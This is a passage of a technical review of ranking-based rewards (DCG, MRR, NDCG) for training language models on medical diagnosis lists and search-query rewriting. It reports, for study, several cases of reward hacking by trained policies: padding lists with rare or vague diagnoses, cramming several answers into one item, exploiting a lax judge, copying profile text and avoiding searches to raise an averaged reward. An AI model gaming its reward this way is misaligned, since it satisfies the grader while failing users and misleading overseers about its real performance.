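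Most medical training questions have a single reference answer. That answer gets grade 1 and everything else gets 0, so the ideal DCG is 1 and NDCG equals DCG.

### Why longer lists score higher

If a policy has listed n diagnoses and adds another with probability p of being right, the expected DCG rises by p × gain / log2(n + 2). This increase is never negative, so an extra diagnosis at the end of the list can never lower the score. At rank 20, a diagnosis with a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of being right still adds 0.01 / log2(21), or about 0.002, to the expected DCG.

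MRR works the same way until the first correct item, after which further items don't change it. The same 1% guess at rank 20 adds 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005. Under an accuracy reward that is 1 if the right answer is anywhere in the list, the guess adds the full 0.01.

The next table shows the expected reward for an invented case with one right answer. The model's five best guesses have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and 20 rare diseases have 1% each.

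| Items listed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| DCG | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.669 |
| MRR | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.562 | 0.571 |

All three rewards are highest for the list of 25. Adding the 20 rare diseases raises accuracy by 0.200, DCG by 0.052 and MRR by 0.015. A doctor would have to read the extra names and perhaps order tests for some, and none of the formulas accounts for that work.

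A cutoff only partly solves the problem. Under DCG@10, a list of 800 items scores the same as its first ten, but the policy always does best by filling all ten places. *SkinFlow* (2026), which trains a model to diagnose skin diseases from images, fixes the number of candidates in advance and rewards the model with the weight of the position where the correct disease first appears. The policy no longer has to decide when to stop, but an obvious case gets as many candidates as an obscure one.

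### Accuracy, reciprocal rank and a judge

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions with ranked lists. GPT-4.1-mini first rewrote 14,382 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, and the policy produced eight answers to each.

The study compared three rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 if the text of the reference answer appears in any item on the list. The MRR reward is the reciprocal rank of the first such item. The judge-based reward uses the MRR formula too, but with GPT-4.1-mini checking whether an item means the same as the reference. Each reward was combined, at equal weight, with a format reward for marking off the reasoning, and none had a term for length.

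In the table, accuracy and MRR are percentages averaged over four sets of medical questions. The judge in the column headings is also GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | Items per list | Accuracy, judge | MRR, judge | MRR, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct prompt | 2.39 | 39.96 | 33.07 | 8.81 |
| Untrained, asked to reason first | 185.72 | 48.53 | 38.51 | 8.87 |
| Trained on accuracy | 5.94 | 56.61 | 40.26 | 16.17 |
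| Trained on MRR | 16.97 | 61.60 | 44.89 | 15.83 |
| Trained on judge-based MRR | 4.46 | 60.90 | 48.68 | 12.16 |

Of the three rewards, the judge-based one produced the highest judge-scored MRR and the shortest lists, but the worst result on exact matching. The same judge, with the same instructions, supplied both the reward and the test score, so the policy might have learned only to suit that judge. A model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge scored 48.00 when GPT-4.1-mini tested it, which makes this less likely.

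It is less clear that MRR is a better reward than accuracy. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the same starting model on MRR again in a later experiment, its judge-scored MRR was 41.59, compared with 44.89 in the earlier run. The accuracy reward gave 40.26, so most of the original gap between the two rewards could be variation between runs.

List training also made the models less accurate when asked for a single short answer. The starting model was right 43% of the time, while the three list-trained models were right 19% to 30% of the time. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, the retitled January 2026 revision of the paper, finds that imitation is more stable across answer formats than reinforcement learning, and that the instability of reinforcement learning depends strongly on the design of the reward. The original version had concluded, despite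 this drop in accuracy, that reinforcement learning holds up better.

### How much of the length comes from the reward

The incentive for length may not explain the average of 16.97 items under MRR, though Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute it to that. The accuracy reward has a stronger incentive for length, yet its lists averaged only 5.94 items, and the lists in the second MRR run averaged 4.71.

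A few very long answers could explain the higher figure. The first MRR-trained model's answers averaged 319 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,154. This would happen if about 2% of the answers reached the 8,192-token limit and the rest were about as short as in the other two runs. If each of the long answers listed around 600 items, the average number of items would rise from 5 to 17.

Other starting models had much bigger problems. The next table gives the average number of items per list. OpenThinker3 is a general reasoning model, m1 had learned medical reasoning by imitating a larger model, and AlphaMed had already been trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions.

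| Starting model | Untrained, asked to reason first | Accuracy reward | MRR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.80 | 808 | 735 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.56 | 801 | 5.79 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 4.76 | 831 | 814 |
| m1-7B | 19.03 | 773 | 719 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 55.74 | 4.83 | 5.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 185.72 | 5.94 | 16.97 |

After training, the average list had more than 700 items in four of the six models with the accuracy reward and in three of the six with the MRR reward. These lists ended mainly because the answers reached the token limit. The two models that wrote the longest lists before training, however, wrote short ones afterwards.

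The incentive alone can't explain these lengths, because it was the same for every model in a column, yet most averages are close to either 5 or 800. A policy tuned to the value of each extra guess would more likely stop somewhere in between. The very long lists look more like a failure to stop, which also happens without any such reward. MedGemma 4B, a medical model included in the comparison without further training, averaged 95 items with a direct prompt and 483 when asked to reason first, many of them repeats. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate answers to multiple-choice questions averaged 142 items when asked for a list. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen few lists in training may give a low probability to the token that ends one.

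The reward still matters because it does nothing to correct the fault. Under accuracy or MRR, a list with the right disease first gets the same score whether it stops there or repeats itself for 800 lines. If the right disease has not yet appeared, adding lines can raise the score but cannot lower it.

The best evidence that the reward itself lengthens lists comes from two runs of Qwen2.5-7B with the direct prompt. The model averaged 2.39 items per list before training, 9.51 after training with MRR as the reward, and 615 after training with accuracy. As the derivation predicts, lists grew longer under accuracy than under MRR. Even this evidence is imperfect, because many of the 615 items were repeats, which can't raise the score.

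Long lists also distort comparisons between models. With training on accuracy, Qwen3-4B's list accuracy rose from 53.0% to 71.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5%, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues call Qwen3-4B competitive with Gemini. But Qwen3-4B's lists averaged 801 items, while Gemini's averaged 3.4. The accuracy gain came mostly from extra guesses, since Qwen3-4B's judge-scored MRR rose only from 40.5 to 40.6, below Gemini's 58.9.

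Starting from a model already trained on multiple-choice questions may help keep lists short, since AlphaMed's lists stayed short under both rewards. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mix of multiple-choice and list questions, and none of these runs averaged more than about ten items per list. This is weak evidence that mixing helps, because the same model's lists had not grown out of control when it trained on list questions alone with the reasoning prompt.

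### Several answers in one item

A policy can get around a limit on the number of items by putting several answers into one item. In another run, Taveekitworachai and colleagues asked for a single short answer and gave a reward of 1 if the reference appeared anywhere in the text. The policy learned to write several answers in the space for one. Its judge-scored accuracy on short answers fell from 43% to 25%, because the judge is instructed to reject combined answers. The policy also combined answers when writing lists, where its accuracy was only 3.6%.

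This is reward hacking in the everyday sense, and the judge-based reward was also open to it. The judge's full instructions have 14 rules, including bans on several answers at one rank, overly broad terms and filler. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained with a short judge prompt that left these rules out, the policy gave vague or grouped answers. The training reward was higher than with the full rules, but judge-scored MRR on the test questions fell from 48.68 to 26.19. The lists averaged only 3.53 items, so the problem could not be detected from their length.

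The full rules may also help explain why the judge-trained model's lists stayed short. With exact matching, a policy can earn more reward by listing the same disease under several names, since only one wording may match the reference. The judge accepts synonyms, so the extra names are unnecessary, and its rules treat repeated versions of one concept as invalid.

### A penalty that leaves one item

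The most direct control on length is a penalty. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by

max(0, 1 − λ(L − 1)),

where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.3, a list of two keeps 70% of its reward, a list of four keeps 10% and a list of five gets nothing.

The formula shows when a second item is worth adding. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the first and second items are right. Under MRR, one item earns p₁ on average and two earn (p₁ + p₂/2)(1 − λ). The second item therefore pays only if

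p₂ / p₁ > 2λ / (1 − λ).

When λ is 1/3 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1. The second guess can't be more likely than the first in a well-ordered list, so the best list always has one item. The results with Qwen2.5-7B closely match this.

| λ | Second item pays if p₂/p₁ is above | Items per list | Accuracy, judge | MRR, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.71 | 54.95 | 41.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 36.02 | 33.40 |
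| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 28.64 | 27.71 |
| 0.5 | never | 1.01 | 26.02 | 26.01 |
| 0.9 | never | 1.03 | 27.07 | 27.05 |

The penalty also stopped the models from producing very long lists. With λ = 0.3 and the accuracy reward, three models that had averaged about 800 items per list averaged only 1.2 to 1.4. Their list accuracy fell from 57–66% to 27–33%.

Penalised models did not make up for this with a better first choice. An answer below first place earns at most half credit under MRR, so the unpenalised model in the table must have had the right answer first at least 28% of the time. The one-item models were right 26% or 27% of the time. For λ of 0.3 or more, their list answers averaged only about 11 tokens, too few for written reasoning, so they may have lost more than list length. On separate short-answer tests, however, the penalised models scored 46% to 48%, against 35% for the unpenalised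 one.

A smaller penalty might have preserved useful lists. Even at the lowest value tested, λ = 0.1, a list of 11 or more items gets no reward. With λ = 0.01, adding a second item would raise the expected reward if that item were at least 2% as likely as the first, and a list of 800 items would still get no reward.

### A reward that falls with rank and length

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built the list's length into the formula itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses and requests tests. It then reads the results and gives a final diagnosis. A larger Qwen model checks whether the right disease is in the list and at which rank. If it is at rank i in a list of n, the reward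 is

R = e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−j/τ), summed over ranks j = 1 to n,

and otherwise it is zero. Each rank has a weight that shrinks by a constant factor, and the reward is the right answer's share of the total weight. A longer list has more total weight, so each share is smaller. The setting τ controls how quickly the weights shrink.

| Position of the right answer | List of 1 | List of 2 | List of 5 | List of 10 |
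|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, τ = 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.715 | 0.713 |
| Rank 2, τ = 0.8 | | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| Rank 1, τ = 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.505 | 0.487 |
| Rank 2, τ = 1.5 | | 0.339 | 0.259 | 0.250 |

Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for cases with only the initial information and to 1.5 for cases with test results, so that the model lists many diseases at first and narrows the list later. They prove that the reward is higher when the correct diagnosis appears earlier in a list of the same length, or at the same rank in a shorter list.

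Those proofs take the position of the right answer as given. A policy that doesn't know the answer has to maximise the expected reward, which is

Σ p(i) · e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−i/τ), with both sums over ranks i = 1 to n.

This is a weighted average of the items' probabilities of being right. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best list contains only the likeliest diagnosis, whatever the value of τ. In the invented case above, a one-item list earns 0.400, while a ten-item list earns 0.333 with τ = 0.8 and 0.263 with τ = 1.5. Taken literally, the reward discourages the broad first list that a low τ is meant to encourage.

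A low τ does reduce the penalty for extra items. Hua and colleagues say that as τ approaches zero, the reward becomes 1 for any list that contains the right answer. But in that limit the formula gives 1 if the right diagnosis is first and 0 if it is lower down. Extra diagnoses below the first therefore neither lower nor raise the reward.

In practice, the model's lists never came close to being as short as one diagnosis. The training prompt allowed at most ten diagnoses, and the experiments compared a 0/1 reward for including the correct diagnosis with three settings of the new formula. In each of the last three rows, the first value of τ is for lists made without test results and the second is for lists made with them.

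| Reward | Right diagnosis in first list | Final diagnosis right | Items in first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 for inclusion | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8, then 0.8 | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5, then 1.5 | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Under the 0/1 reward, the policy listed almost as many diagnoses as the cap allowed, as expected from the derivation. The new formula shortened the lists by only one to two items. Nearly all of its penalty falls on the first few extra items, so a policy that starts with long lists gains little by trimming them. With τ = 0.8 in the invented case, cutting a list from ten items to nine raises the expected reward by about 0.000003, far less than the 0.1 bonus for requesting suitable tests.

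The changing τ gave the best final diagnoses, and its lead of about six points is larger than the uncertainty Hua and colleagues report for that model (35.3% to 39.7%). The reason for the lead is less clear, because the run with τ = 1.5 throughout used the same reward for cases with test results and scored only 31.6%. A better first list may lead the model to request more useful tests. With one run per setting, some of the difference could be chance. The 0/1 reward's first-list accuracy is within the main model's uncertainty range, so there is no clear gain on that measure.

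Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation for a model of the same size, scoring 64.8% against 49.6% on the first list and 38.2% against 30.1% on the final diagnosis. Hua and colleagues also report that their model's first lists slightly beat those of QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, which scored 63.6%. They don't give the length of QwQ-32B's lists, and longer lists have an advantage on this measure. On the final diagnosis, where there is only one guess, QwQ-32B led by 48.2% to 38.2%.

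Hua and colleagues also saw the policy exploit the reward by adding rare diseases to every case and using broad categories that the checker accepted as a match for many diseases. The researchers introduced a penalty of 0.3 for a diagnosis that contradicts the facts or is too vague. The checker rejects an item as too vague if it fits most of the alternatives that the original doctors considered.

The trained model still padded its lists. For a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid, it listed ten diagnoses, eight of which began with "metastatic", including metastatic lipoma. Lipomas are benign tumours of fat and do not normally spread. The correct diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, was not on the list.

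This formula and the penalty in the previous study both scale down the reward, so a list without the right answer scores zero whatever its length. One could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each item, much as Zhu and colleagues did for films beyond the twentieth. With DCG and a penalty of 0.02 per item, the best list in the invented case has four diagnoses. But if every rollout for a hard case misses the right answer, the rewards differ only because of list length, and GRPO magnifies that difference as it does with format rewards. Training would then teach the policy to write shorter lists for hard cases, which need a wider search.

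### One reference answer when several are valid

All these rewards compare the list with one reference diagnosis, although more than one may be reasonable given what is known about the patient. To see how much this matters, Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared the judge-trained model's lists for 1,149 medical exam questions from MedQA with sets of answers that experts had marked as valid.

Exact matching against the single reference counted 233 lists as correct and another 43 as wrong even though they contained a valid answer. Including those 43 raises accuracy from 20% to 24%, so about one in six of the lists with a valid answer had been counted as wrong. Exact matching also misses valid answers that are worded differently, so both accuracy figures are probably too low.

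Correct lists often missed some of the valid answers when there were several. Of the 233 correct lists, 133 contained every valid answer, but 78 of those were for questions with only one. Of the 155 lists for questions with several valid answers, 55 were complete. MRR does not reward completeness, whereas DCG would give credit for each valid answer if the grades were based on the experts' full set of answers. For a question with two valid answers, a list with only one of them, in first place, would score an NDCG of 0.61, and a list with both in the top two places would score 1.

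A strong length penalty makes a narrow answer key more harmful. Suppose two diagnoses are equally reasonable but the key contains only one. Under MRR, a policy that lists both earns at least 0.5, while a policy that names one earns 1 or 0 depending on whether it names the one in the key. Some of the extra items these rewards encourage are therefore a sensible response to an incomplete key.

*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) handles several correct answers differently. It trains a model to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from their medical history. Each rollout produces a single diagnosis, and each distinct correct diagnosis adds one unit to the group's total reward, however many rollouts produce it. The total is therefore higher when a group covers several correct diagnoses than when it repeats one. The reward still can't reinforce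 a correct diagnosis that no rollout produces, so the method adds direct training on the full set of correct answers. That set comes from the record of the next visit, but an ordinary exam question comes with only the answer its author chose.

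## Rewriting search queries for a fixed search engine

A search engine can miss a relevant document in its index because the searcher and the author used different words. One remedy is to train a language model to rewrite the query. The model reads the original query and writes a new one, which is run on a search engine that doesn't change during training. The reward is the NDCG@10 of the documents returned.

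The score therefore measures the engine's ranking, which the policy influences only through the query. A rewrite can bring in documents that the original query missed, which a reranker can't do, but the policy can't directly move a document up one place. The relevance grades still refer to the original query, so the ideal DCG is the same for every rewrite and cancels out of GRPO's advantages. The engine's peculiarities still affect the advantages, because a rewrite scores well if this particular engine responds well to it, whether or not it expresses the searcher's need more clearly.

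In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, using proximal policy optimization without any examples of good rewrites. They tried it with BM25 and with dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

| Test set | BM25, original query | BM25, rewritten | Dense retriever | Dense, original query | Dense, rewritten |
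|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.147 | 0.340 | BGE | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| FEVER | 0.442 | 0.664 | BGE | 0.825 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.611 | 0.631 | BGE | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| SciFact | 0.573 | 0.646 | E5 | 0.645 | 0.664 |
| MS MARCO, science | 0.388 | 0.411 | Contriever | 0.311 | 0.361 |

The gains with BM25 look large partly because the starting scores are low. *QUESTER* (Satouf, Zong and colleagues, 2025), which also rewrites queries for BM25, reports scores for the original queries of 0.31 to 0.32 on NFCorpus, 0.651 on FEVER and 0.679 on SciFact. Compared with those baselines, DeepRetrieval's rewrites score slightly higher on NFCorpus and FEVER and lower on SciFact. With BGE, the rewrites scored barely higher than the original queries on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one passage.

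### How a policy comes to copy the query

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to rewrite queries for BGE. When they reproduced earlier methods, they found that the models tended to return the original query unchanged. In their rerun, DeepRetrieval scored 0.6681 on HotpotQA, against 0.6633 for the original query, and 0.3676 on NFCorpus, against 0.3677. Copying would produce scores this close to the baseline, but a mix of good and bad rewrites could also average out to them.

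GRPO can lead to copying the original query. Suppose a question has two relevant passages and the original query returns them at ranks 1 and 4. Of eight rollouts, four copy the query, three rewrite it and lose the second passage, and one rewrites it and brings both passages to the top.

| Rollouts | NDCG@10 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0.877 | +0.58 |
| Three weaker rewrites | 0.613 | −1.24 |
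| One better rewrite | 1.000 | +1.42 |

The better rewrite has the highest advantage, but the four copies have a combined advantage of 2.31, all of which reinforces the same text. Copying can therefore spread faster than the better rewrite. Once the policy copies 95% of the time, 44% of 16-rollout groups consist entirely of copies and produce no update.

The prompt can also encourage the model to copy the original query. An earlier method, DMQR-RAG, tells the model to keep the query unchanged if it can't find a better one. Wang and colleagues compared this prompt with one that urges the model to explore, and then added a penalty for returning the original query.

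| Condition, HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Exploratory prompt | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Exploratory prompt and penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The change of prompt had most of the effect. The penalty made the policy change nearly all the remaining queries but did not raise the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original query is sometimes already the best one, so forcing a change does slight harm.

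Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. One version of SAGE subtracts a baseline, such as the group's median, from each NDCG score. GRPO cancels this shift, as it did for REARANK's rewards, so this version should train exactly like plain NDCG unless the program treats some outputs separately. But the two scored 0.6918 and 0.6894 on HotpotQA, and 0.4035 and 0.3776 on NFCorpus. If chance explains those gaps, the penalty's loss of 0.002 on HotpotQA is too small to interpret, while the prompt's gain of 0.023 is probably real.

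### Two readings of copying

Wang and colleagues call copying reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way that fails the intended objective. Their stated objective is to generate an improved query, but BGE does well with the original queries, so a policy that copies them unchanged still receives an average reward of 0.66.

The other reading starts from the searcher's goal of getting good results. A copied query earns the original query's NDCG, with no inflation, and any rewrite that retrieves better documents earns more. If the grades are sound, the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly. Reward hacking requires a case where the score and the goal disagree, so on this reading the problem is a failure to explore, because the policy has stopped looking for a better rewrite. Wang and colleagues also call the situation a "deceptive local optimum", which fits this reading better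 than their label does.

The second reading holds even if the objective is improvement. Rewarding the rewrite's NDCG minus the original query's NDCG would make copying earn zero, but GRPO would cancel this shift too. Because the advantages would not change, training would not change either, so the subtraction can't fix a flaw in the reward.

GPT-4.1, with a prompt and no training, scored 0.7118 on HotpotQA with the same retriever, which is good evidence that better rewrites existed. The ablation also suggests that the cautious policy did not choose well which queries to copy. A policy that copied only when copying was best should have gained more per changed query than the exploratory policy, which gained 0.032. The cautious policy gained 0.015 per changed query, or 0.008 averaged over all queries, compared with leaving every query untouched.

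The retriever may be part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that BGE's developers had trained it on the training questions of HotpotQA, FEVER and MS MARCO, so it already handles questions phrased in the style of those data sets. Even sensible rewrites can lower the score if they leave this style. For example, rewrites by Claude 3.5 Sonnet without written reasoning cut BGE's score on HotpotQA from 0.700 to 0.587. Copying the original question is therefore a good policy for BGE on this benchmark, but it is a poor guide to what would help with another retriever.

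That explanation fits NFCorpus less well, which is not among the three sets Jiang and colleagues name. The DeepRetrieval rerun gained nothing there, although SAGE's versions scored 0.378 to 0.404 with the same retriever. Weak exploration is the more likely cause on NFCorpus, and both causes probably contributed on HotpotQA.

### What a penalty for copying rewards

Wang and colleagues give the penalty for copying the query as 0.02 in their results table and 0.05 in the text. Under GRPO, the difference sometimes doesn't matter. If 15 rollouts copy the query and the sixteenth changes it without affecting the search results, the changed query gets an advantage of +3.87 with either value. If all 16 copy the query, the penalty has no effect.

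The size of the penalty for copying the original query matters when a rewrite does worse than the original. In the example above, suppose a rewrite moves the second relevant passage from rank 4 to rank 5, which lowers NDCG from 0.877 to 0.850. With a penalty of 0.02, copying earns 0.857, which is still more than the rewrite earns. With a penalty of 0.05, copying earns 0.827, so training favours the worse query.

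The penalty also applies only when the two queries are identical. A policy could avoid it by adding a question mark or a redundant word, which would be a clearer case of reward hacking than copying. The 99.8% in the ablation is the share of queries that changed, whether the change was useful or trivial.

In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) on TikTok's video search team took the opposite approach. They sample several rewrites for each query and train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring ones. If the original query beats every rewrite by a set margin, they make it the preferred answer in all the training pairs for that query, so the policy learns to copy the original query when copying works best. This also removes part of the exploration problem, because the original query enters the comparison even if the policy never produced it.

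SAGE's other change gives the policy five rewriting strategies, including adding related terms, clarifying names and splitting a question into parts. These give the policy more ways to depart from the original query, and it states which one it used. One version of the reward divides each rewrite's NDCG by the rank of its strategy within the group, based on average score. This can penalize good rewrites. Suppose strategy A produces scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and strategy B produces 1.0 and 0.3. Strategy B has the lower average, so it ranks second and its perfect score is halved to 0.5, the same reward as A's weaker rewrite.

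### Smoothed NDCG and denser labels

Satouf and colleagues dealt with a different cause of weak learning, rollouts that receive identical rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write keywords for BM25, using questions from MS MARCO. Most of these questions have only one passage marked as relevant, so all ten rollouts in a group may miss it and score zero. Even when rollouts find it, many rewrites produce the same ranking and therefore the same NDCG.

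Their reward uses BM25's numerical scores as well as the order. It treats each document's score as uncertain, so that document i ranks above document j with probability

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j)) / ν)),

where s is the BM25 score and ν sets the amount of smoothing. The reward is the average NDCG over the possible orders. Suppose an irrelevant document scores 12.0 and the only relevant one scores 11.8. Ordinary NDCG is 0.631. With ν = 0.5, the relevant document comes first with probability 0.40, and the smoothed NDCG is 0.78. If the relevant document scored only 10.0, ordinary NDCG would still be 0.631, but the smoothed value would be 0.64. A rewrite that narrows the gap thus earns credit before it changes the order.

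They also replaced the data set's sparse relevance labels with labels from a cross-encoder. The next table gives NDCG@10 averaged over 15 BEIR test sets, calculated with each set's own relevance labels. BM25 with the original queries averaged 0.402.

| Labels used in training | Smoothed NDCG | Ordinary NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| From the cross-encoder | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| From the data set | 0.442 | 0.443 |

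The cross-encoder's labels raised the score by 0.013 with smoothing and by 0.008 without it. Smoothing raised the score by 0.004 with those labels and lowered it by 0.001 with the other set. The results for different values of ν don't clearly support smoothing either. A ν of 0.05 should behave almost like ordinary NDCG, but it scored 0.439, well below ordinary NDCG's 0.451. Differences of a few thousandths may therefore be chance.

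A very deep cutoff is another way to avoid ties at zero. Satouf and colleagues computed the training reward over the first 10,000 documents, so a single relevant passage at rank 500 still earns 0.11. With a cutoff of 100, the average fell to 0.448.

Smoothing creates a small loophole that lets the policy raise its reward without changing the search results. BM25 adds up a score for each query word, so writing every word twice doubles all the scores and the gaps between them. If the relevant document already leads by 0.5, this raises the smoothed NDCG from 0.90 to 0.96. In a published example, the policy turned "veggie chicken" into a query with "chicken" twelve times and "vegetable" six times. Repetition can also be legitimate, since it gives important words more weight in BM25, and the good scores on ordinary NDCG suggest that it did no serious harm.

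### Fitting one retriever or reranker

A policy trained with one search engine may learn little beyond which rewrites work well on that engine. *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the benefit of a rewrite can depend on the program that uses it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues train a rewriter to write out its reasoning about the query once. A reranker then reads that text along with the original query and the candidate passages. The table gives the change in NDCG@10 on BRIGHT, compared with the original query alone, with each of three Qwen models as the reranker.

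| Rewriter | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.002 | −0.026 | +0.003 |
| DeepRetrieval | +0.001 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| TongSearch | −0.006 | −0.015 | +0.002 |
| QReason | +0.024 | +0.011 | +0.014 |

The first three rewriters were built for the retrieval stage, and none of them helps all three rerankers. QReason's training reward is NDCG@10 from one fixed reranker plus the share of known relevant passages that a judge finds to match the rewrite. A rewrite that exploits the reranker but doesn't match those passages would lose the second part of the reward.

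With Qwen2.5-32B as the reranker, the full method scored 0.352, and removing either NDCG or the second term lowered this to 0.339. Both terms help, but the ablation used a single reranker, so it doesn't show that the second term prevents overfitting to one reranker. The consistent gains on three rerankers are better evidence, though they come from the whole method and not the second term alone.

A more direct remedy is to vary the engine during training. In *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that reads the top passages from a first search before it rewrites the query. The reward was NDCG@10 plus recall over the first 100 documents, computed with either BM25 or the dense retriever E5, chosen at random. They then tested the policy with BGE, which they had not used in training. The table shows NDCG@10 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters,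 before any training and after reinforcement learning alone.

| Retriever | TREC 2019, untrained | TREC 2019, trained | TREC 2020, untrained | TREC 2020, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.618 | 0.660 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| E5 | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| BGE, not used in training | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Training helped with the two retrievers that supplied the reward and slightly hurt with BGE, which did not. On a much larger set of MS MARCO questions, however, the score with BGE rose from 0.369 to 0.418, so some of what the policy learned carried over to a retriever it had not trained with. The full method, which first imitates successful rewrites, beat the original queries with BGE on all three sets. Training with two retrievers seems to have reduced the policy's dependence on any one engine but not removed it.

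In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the trained policy raises the score another way, by in effect answering the question and then searching for its own answer. For the query "definition of dignity for kids", the first search missed the relevant dictionary entry. The policy added a definition, "the quality or state of being worthy, honored, or esteemed", which matches the missing entry word for word. This finds the right passage when the model remembers the answer correctly. When it doesn't, the rewritten query would favour passages that repeat the mistake, so SAGE's prompt tells the model not to insert assumed answers.

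### When a model supplies the labels

Human grades cover few of the documents that a new query might return, so some teams use a language model to grade the results during training. The policy can then receive higher reward because of the grader's mistakes as well as the engine's.

In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to write a search plan for the games platform Roblox, including a cleaned-up query, extra queries and filters. A language model marks each returned game as relevant or not, and the search reward is the NDCG of that list. For real queries, the team also knew which games players had gone on to play or click, so they could compare the language model's grades with what players did.

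The model-graded NDCG averaged 0.821 when the game that players wanted came first, and still averaged 0.586 when that game was missing from the top 20. The grader rates only the games on the list, so a list of plausible games can score well without the one players wanted.

Three versions of the 4-billion-parameter policy show how much the two measures can differ. GR-DPO learns offline from a fixed set of scored rollouts.

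| Training | NDCG, model's grades | NDCG@20, player behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.701 | 0.452 |
| GR-DPO, search reward only | 0.732 | 0.506 |
| GR-DPO, seven rewards | 0.715 | 0.541 |

Training on the search reward alone gave the higher score on the model's grades but the lower one on player behaviour. It still improved on the imitation stage by both measures, so the policy had not only learned to exploit the grader. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to poor credit assignment, since one score for the whole plan doesn't indicate which part was at fault. But increasing the search reward further didn't help players. GRPO raised it to 0.750, while the MRR for the games players wanted was 0.474, nearly the same as the 0.473 with GR-DPO.

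Averaging seven rewards created a different loophole. The program left the extra-query reward out of the average if the policy wrote no extra queries, and left out the search reward if the policy decided that no search was needed. These two rewards tended to be the lowest. With the imitation-trained policy's average scores, leaving out the extra-query reward raises the mean from 0.82 to 0.86. During GRPO training, the policy learned to write fewer extra queries and to avoid searching. Scoring a missing part as zero would close this loophole, but it would also penalise the policy for not searching when no search is needed.

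*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from LinkedIn, found policies exploiting a judge more obviously. The policy reads a member's profile and writes a short job-search query. During training, Qwen3-8B grades the query from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the program rescales the grade to between −1 and 1. No search is run. A good query names the person's role and skills but leaves out details such as employers and dates, which would narrow the search to jobs like the ones they already have.

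The first rubric did not forbid copying from the profile, and the policy learned to copy long passages from it. The team then revised the rubric. In one GRPO run, they also added a rule that gives a query −1, without sending it to the judge, if it repeats six consecutive words or a range of dates from the profile. A larger Llama model with a stricter rubric served as an independent judge.

| Training | Training judge | Independent judge | Characters per query |
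|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.282 | 0.595 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, first rubric | −0.815 | −0.646 | 105.9 |
| GRPO, revised rubric | 0.374 | 0.559 | 17.1 |
| GRPO, revised rubric and rule | 0.548 | 0.706 | 17.2 |
| RLOO, revised rubric | 0.525 | 0.688 | 17.2 |

The first policy scores so badly because both judges in the table use the revised rubric. With that rubric alone, GRPO raised the training judge's score but lowered the independent judge's by 0.036, which is barely outside the margin of error. Adding the rule then produced a gain of 0.147.

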